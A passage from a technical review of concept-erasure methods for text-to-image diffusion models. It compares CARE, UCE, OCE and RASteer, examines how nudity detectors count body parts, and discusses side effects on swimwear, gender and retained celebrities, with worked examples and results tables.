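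Similar styles still suffer. Erasing Rembrandt with CASteer gave Van Gogh's pictures an FID of 310, and RASteer reduced this only to 184.

For nudity, RASteer left 13 detections on the I2P prompts and CASteer left 24, or 10 and 18 excluding bellies, feet and armpits. On captions of everyday scenes, RASteer's pictures were closer to the original model's by LPIPS (0.304 compared with 0.351), although FID was nearly the same (17.5 and 17.8). The retained concepts were a person, a dog, a car, a pizza, a train and a bench. None of these involves much bare skin, so the test doesn't show whether removing nudity also changes pictures of swimmers or marble statues.

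### Weighting the direction by retained concepts

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, introduce CARE, which reduces the overlap more gradually. It edits the value vectors in cross-attention and builds on AdaVD, which removes each value vector's component along the target's own value vector, t. For a celebrity, t contains features of faces in general as well as of that person. CARE replaces t with

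d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t.

The rows of B are the value vectors of M retained concepts, usually six. The matrix BᵀB/M is large in directions where these vectors have large components, so its inverse shrinks the components of t in those directions. The number γ limits this effect.

If t = (0.6, 0.8) and the retained concepts have an average squared value of 1 in the first entry and 0 in the second, then γ = 1 gives d = (0.6/2, 0.8/1) = (0.3, 0.8), or (0.35, 0.94) when rescaled to unit length. With γ = 0.2, the rescaled d is (0.12, 0.99). As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t outside the span of the retained concepts. When γ is very large, CARE becomes AdaVD.

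Upman and colleagues call BᵀB/M a covariance, but they don't subtract the average of the retained concepts. Leaving the average in helps because CARE should protect whatever all the retained faces share.

When Bruce Lee was erased, his CLIP score fell to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD, and Tom Cruise's FID fell from 13.1 to 5.9. A smaller test shows the trade-off at different values of γ. Anne Hathaway is the retained celebrity in the last column.

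| γ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee erased | FID, Tom Cruise | CLIP score, Melania Trump erased | FID, Anne Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 4.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| AdaVD | 19.0 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

The unedited model scores 30.8 for Bruce Lee and 29.8 for Melania Trump, so a γ of 0.1 or less erases almost nothing. For Bruce Lee, the whole change happens between 0.1 and 0.2, although Upman and colleagues describe γ as a dial between erasure and preservation.

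This result seems to conflict with RASteer, which still erased Snoopy after completely removing the shared part. The results may differ because RASteer uses differences between paired prompts, which cancel much of the content that all pictures share. CARE uses whole value vectors, so far more of the target may lie within the span of the retained concepts.

The choice of retained concepts also affects erasure. When Upman and colleagues protected people related to Bruce Lee, his CLIP score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, because the protected span then contained more of what identifies him. Erasing several targets at once can be harder. With Snoopy and Mickey erased together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

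CARE may also do more harm than FID suggests. After it erased only Snoopy, images of SpongeBob had a low FID of 7.4, but their CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7. With AdaVD, the CLIP score hardly changed. CARE's two results are hard to reconcile, since images that closely resemble the originals should match the prompt about equally well. Upman and colleagues did not test nudity.

### When exact preservation is impossible

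Weight edits involve the same conflict. UCE is designed to replace the target while leaving the retained concepts unchanged. It minimizes the total squared error across both goals, so it may not meet either one exactly.

Suppose a layer initially passes its input on unchanged, and we want to replace the target (0.6, 0.8) with zero while retaining the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best compromise halves the target to (0.3, 0.4) and moves (1, 0) to (0.82, −0.24). The target moves by 0.5 and the retained concept by 0.3, a ratio of 0.6, which in this example is also the cosine between the two concepts.

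Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. UCE changes a retained concept at least λ times as much as it changes the target, where λ is the correlation between the two after adjusting for all the concepts in the calculation. If the target and the retained concepts are linearly independent, λ is zero and UCE can erase the target without changing the retained concepts. These two goals conflict when the target is a combination of retained concepts, as in the example.

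Their own method allows only weight changes that leave the keys and values of a listed set of retained concepts exactly as they were. The same then holds for every linear combination of those concepts' embeddings, so the method can't erase a target that is itself such a combination. It also doesn't guarantee that any other embedding is preserved. CLIP's text encoder gives a word a different vector in each prompt, so protecting "swimsuit" doesn't fully protect "a woman in a red swimsuit on a crowded beach".

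### Rotating a subspace

Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) works with whole subspaces. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) began with a small experiment on pictures of cats. Halving all the key and value weights hardly changed the pictures. Rotating each layer's weights together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the image. They concluded that a concept depends on the directions of the weights, while image quality depends on the angles between them.

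OCE therefore multiplies each weight matrix by a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. It computes the span of the targets' vectors and the span of their harmless replacements' vectors. It then finds the rotation that best moves the targets towards the replacements while keeping retained concepts and words from ordinary captions close to where they were.

A rotation moves the target vector rather than deleting it, and it also moves other vectors in the same plane. For example, a quarter turn that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) also takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Sun and colleagues note that the resulting images may show something in between the target and its replacement.

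They compared three versions of the method by erasing 100 celebrities and retaining 100 others.

| Erased celebrities treated as | Retained celebrities treated as | Erased celebrities recognized | Retained celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors | Separate vectors | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| One subspace | One subspace | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| One subspace | Separate vectors | 3.4% | 94.4% |

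Treating the targets as one subspace improved both erasure and preservation. Protecting each retained celebrity separately added only about one percentage point more, in a test with 500 images per group. Because the subspace combines 100 people, its success doesn't show that any one person is represented by several directions.

Sun and colleagues report that OCE lowered the nudity detection rate on I2P from 52 to 11 percent. Repeating the edit on inputs that still produced nudity lowered the rate to 5 percent, while FID on everyday scenes rose slightly, from 38.3 to 39.7. The training-based method STEREO had a detection rate of 1 percent and an FID of 47.1.

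### What a nudity count includes

Most of these nudity results depend on NudeNet, whose totals include many body parts that few people would call nudity. Bellies, feet and armpits make up more than half of Wu and colleagues' detections for the unedited model. *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts male chests, so a barefoot man in swimming trunks could add six or more detections to its total.

Other papers count nudity differently. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 330 are armpits. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) counts only genitalia, female breasts, buttocks and anuses, which is closer to the usual meaning of nudity.

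A lower number of detections can mean that the model draws the same people with clothes on, or that it draws fewer people, shows them from further away or produces broken images. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) reports, for example, that an ESD-style method on the Z-Image model achieved a lower rate of unsafe images only by severely damaging ordinary ones. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reduced detections from 646 to 15 and cautions that such strict suppression may affect related content.

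NudeNet can also label faces and covered body parts. Counting these in the same images would help show whether the model added clothing or removed the person, but erasure papers usually report only exposed parts. *CGCE* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini, a language model that can view images, to classify each picture as safe or unsafe. This avoids the fixed list of body parts, but it doesn't show whether the person in the prompt is still there.

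*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure of excess erasure, called the genital ratio difference. It is the percentage of breasts, genitalia and buttocks that a method removes, minus the percentage of feet, armpits and bellies it removes. A method that removes 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second scores 10 points.

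| Method | Genital ratio difference |
|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | 12.0 |
| ESD-x | 10.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 6.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 3.8 |
| MACE | 3.5 |
| ESD-u | −0.3 |
| SalUn | −6.4 |

SalUn, which uses unsafe images to find the weights to retrain, removed ordinary body parts more thoroughly than explicit ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

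The scores for Safe Latent Diffusion fall as its strength increases. This could mean that stronger guidance affects more of the body, but any very strong erasure will score low, because a method scores zero if it removes everything. A method that removes nothing also scores zero. Even a perfect edit would remove some harmless body parts, since clothing a nude figure usually covers the belly.

### Bodies, gender and swimwear

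In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured how erasing nudity from a model affects other concepts. They generated 200 pictures per concept before and after the erasure and compared the CLIP scores. The scores fell most for "naked", "men", "women" and "person", and hardly changed for "bamboo" and "garbage truck". Erasing garbage trucks instead of nudity harmed boats, cars and buses. In both cases the damage was mainly to related concepts, as the geometry predicts.

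Erasure methods often protect a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. Bui and colleagues found that these prompts are not especially sensitive to erasure, so protecting them does little for the concepts that erasure is likely to damage. Protecting "person" worked much better. Their method repeatedly searches for the concept that the current edit changes most, then trains the model to preserve it.

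The clearest evidence of a badly chosen target involves gender. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced RECE, reports that almost all of the 60 pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the prompt "nudity" showed female bodies. RECE and most of the methods it was compared with removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. A direction estimated from this word is partly a direction for women's bodies. Steering away from it could change images of clothed women and miss some nude men, even if nudity itself had only one direction.

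Whether removing a single nudity direction also changes swimwear depends on what the researcher compares nudity with to find that direction. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first measuring bare skin and the second measuring exposed genitals or breasts. A person in a coat is (0, 0), a person in a swimsuit is (2, 0) and a nude person is (2, 1). The difference between nude and coat is (2, 1). Projecting out that direction turns the swimsuit vector into (0.4, −0.8), which removes 80 percent of its bare skin. The difference between nude and swimsuit is (0, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves the swimsuit vector unchanged and turns the nude vector into the swimsuit vector.

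Few studies have measured this effect directly. *D-Scope* included swimwear among its hard cases, but it tested only whether a feature could detect nudity, not how erasure changed images of swimwear. Three of Cai and colleagues' 16 prototypes for sexual content represent lingerie and swimwear, so subtracting one of them would probably change harmless beach pictures.

There is even less evidence on skin tone and body shape. If most of the nude pictures used to find a direction show slim people with light skin, the direction will contain those features too, and steering away from it could change the skin tone and build of clothed people. Researchers could check by generating the same clothed people before and after an erasure and measuring both features. Bui and colleagues' CLIP scores would not reflect such changes, because a picture of a woman still matches "woman" if her skin becomes darker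 or lighter.

Medical images raise a different problem, because a picture in an anatomy textbook may contain the same exposed body parts as a pornographic one. If we add a third number to the nude vector for medical context, so that the anatomy picture is (2, 1, 3), projecting out (0, 1, 0) still removes the exposed parts. No choice of comparison prompt solves this, because the harmless picture contains the feature that the edit removes. The edit would need a gate that detects the medical context and switches the steering off.

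### More directions, more overlap

Adding directions to a projection can only increase the damage it does at that site. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors, removing them takes

(u₁·h)² + (u₂·h)² + …

from the squared length of a harmless vector h. No term can be negative, so each further direction leaves the loss the same or makes it larger.

But the terms can differ greatly in size. Removing one direction with a cosine of 0.6 to h removes 36 percent of h's squared length, while removing fifty random directions in a 768-dimensional space removes about 6.5 percent on average. The number of directions therefore matters less than how much of the removed subspace lies within the span of retained concepts.

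Additional directions for a real concept are unlikely to be random, because they tend to lie near related concepts. Removing them can therefore damage those related concepts, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest how this damage can build up as more celebrities are erased. The table shows how often a face-recognition system still recognized the celebrities that the model was meant to keep.

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
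|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| MACE | 96.7% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 90.9% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 80.0% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

All four methods did more damage as the number of targets grew, but at very different rates. With 100 targets, OCE did less damage than RECE did with ten. The targets are different people, so the table is only indirect evidence about erasing a single concept that spans several directions.

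How much harmless content changes also depends on how researchers find the additional directions. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects activations for prompts that all express the target, subtracts their weighted average and keeps the main directions of what remains. It then penalizes changes outside this subspace. Because it subtracts the average, the subspace may represent different backgrounds and poses better than it represents a target such as nudity. *GRACE* nevertheless reduced FID for retained concepts by 52 percent compared with the average of five other methods. Either the subspace contains enough of the target, or other parts of the method, such as a gate that applies the edit only when needed, protect harmless content.

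Steering at more layers can also add damage without improving the erasure. When Wu and colleagues steered only the low and middle cross-attention layers, CLIP recognized Snoopy in 10.8 percent of pictures, and the characters meant to be kept had an average FID of 61.7. Adding the high layers left the recognition rate unchanged but raised the FID to 70.8.
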